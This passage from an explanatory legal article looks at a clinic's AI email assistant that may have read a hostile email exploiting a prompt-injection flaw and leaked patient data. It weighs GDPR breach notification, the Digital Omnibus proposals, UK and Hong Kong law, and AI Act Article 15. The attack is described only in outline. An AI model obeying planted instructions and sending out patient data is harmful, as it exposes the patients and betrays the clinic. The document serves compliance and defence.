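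The clinic could still search its mailbox for the hostile message, which would have arrived by email and may still be there. The provider should be able to describe what to look for. The clinic could also check its mail server's records for unfamiliar recipients, although these would not show data that left from the provider's servers. Under Article 28, the clinic can ask which records the provider searched, how far back they go and whether the affected feature was active on the clinic's account.

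If the search finds nothing, the clinic should write down what it checked and why it decided not to notify. It could tell the AEPD voluntarily, but telling thousands of patients about a leak that may never have happened would alarm them and give them little to act on. Compensation would be unlikely. In the MediaMarktSaturn case, the court said that a purely hypothetical risk of misuse isn't enough for compensation, although the shop in that case could show that the other customer had not read the documents.

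If the clinic finds a hostile message from October that was built to exploit the flaw, it should probably notify the regulator within 72 hours of confirming what the message was, and explain what remains uncertain. The assistant may well have read the message while answering a routine question. The clinic couldn't prove that data had left, but waiting for proof that no longer exists would make the duty to notify meaningless. The GDPR doesn't settle this case clearly, and a regulator could reasonably take a stricter or more lenient view.

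The clinic could avoid some of this trouble with a contract that requires the provider to report serious flaws after fixing them, keep certain logs for an agreed period and search those logs for signs that anyone exploited the flaws.

### Has the Digital Omnibus changed these rules?

The rules on reporting breaches had not changed by December 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to several EU digital laws, including the GDPR. The Council of the EU, which represents the member states' governments, agreed on its negotiating position on 21 October 2026, but this position isn't a law (Diario Sabemos, *Bruselas quiere simplificar el RGPD*, 2026). Negotiations can begin only when the European Parliament has its own position, which Rudl expects in February (*Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, 2026).

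KIberblick's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026) describes changes that would give organisations 96 hours instead of 72 to report a breach to the authority, and would require them to report only breaches likely to create a high risk for people. In the clinic's timeline, the deadline would move from Friday to Saturday.

The higher threshold would make much more difference. At present, the clinic may have to report a minor leak, such as an appointment reminder its assistant sent to the wrong patient. Under the proposal, it usually wouldn't. This would save work, but authorities would receive fewer early signs of a problem with a particular agent. Small leaks at fifty clinics could reveal a flaw that no single clinic would recognise.

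The EU's data protection authorities don't seem to regard this as a serious loss. According to Bright Defense's *EU Digital Omnibus Seeks 96-Hour GDPR Breach Deadline*, their joint opinion in February supported both the higher threshold and the longer deadline. McDermott's *EU Proposes Major GDPR and Data Act Reforms* explains that the proposal also includes a common template for notices and a list of situations likely to create a high risk. The list could help with agents if it specified how to treat a hostile message whose effects nobody can trace.

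The Commission wanted organisations to send their reports to a single entry point for the whole EU, while the Council prefers one in each country, according to White in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*. Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the Council's position, so the details could still change.

### The UK, Hong Kong and the AI Act

The UK kept the GDPR's main rules on security and breaches when it left the EU, including the 72-hour deadline. A British clinic would notify the ICO. The Bulgarian judgment came after Brexit, so British courts may take it into account but don't have to follow it. The UK's version of the law still requires controllers to be able to demonstrate appropriate security.

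Hong Kong's privacy ordinance requires organisations that control personal data to take all practicable steps to protect it, and to use contracts or other means to make their processors protect it too. As of 2025, the ordinance imposed no general duty to report breaches, although the PCPD encouraged it. Patients of a Hong Kong clinic might therefore be less likely to hear about a leak.

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires AI systems to withstand outsiders' attempts to change their behaviour by exploiting weaknesses, but it applies only to systems the Act classifies as high-risk. It covers inputs designed to make a model err, which seems to include planted instructions, though it doesn't mention prompt injection by name. Like the GDPR, it requires measures appropriate to the risk, but they don't have to stop every attack.

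The clinic's assistant probably isn't high-risk while it answers mail and books appointments. It could become high-risk if the clinic used it to decide which emergency patients to see first. The duty under Article 15 falls mainly on the maker of the system, who can change the model and its safeguards, whereas the GDPR places most of the responsibility on the clinic. High-risk systems were due to meet these requirements from August 2026, but according to KIberblick, the part of the Digital Omnibus that postpones the AI Act's deadlines took effect in July. For now, the GDPR is therefore the more important law for the clinic's assistant.
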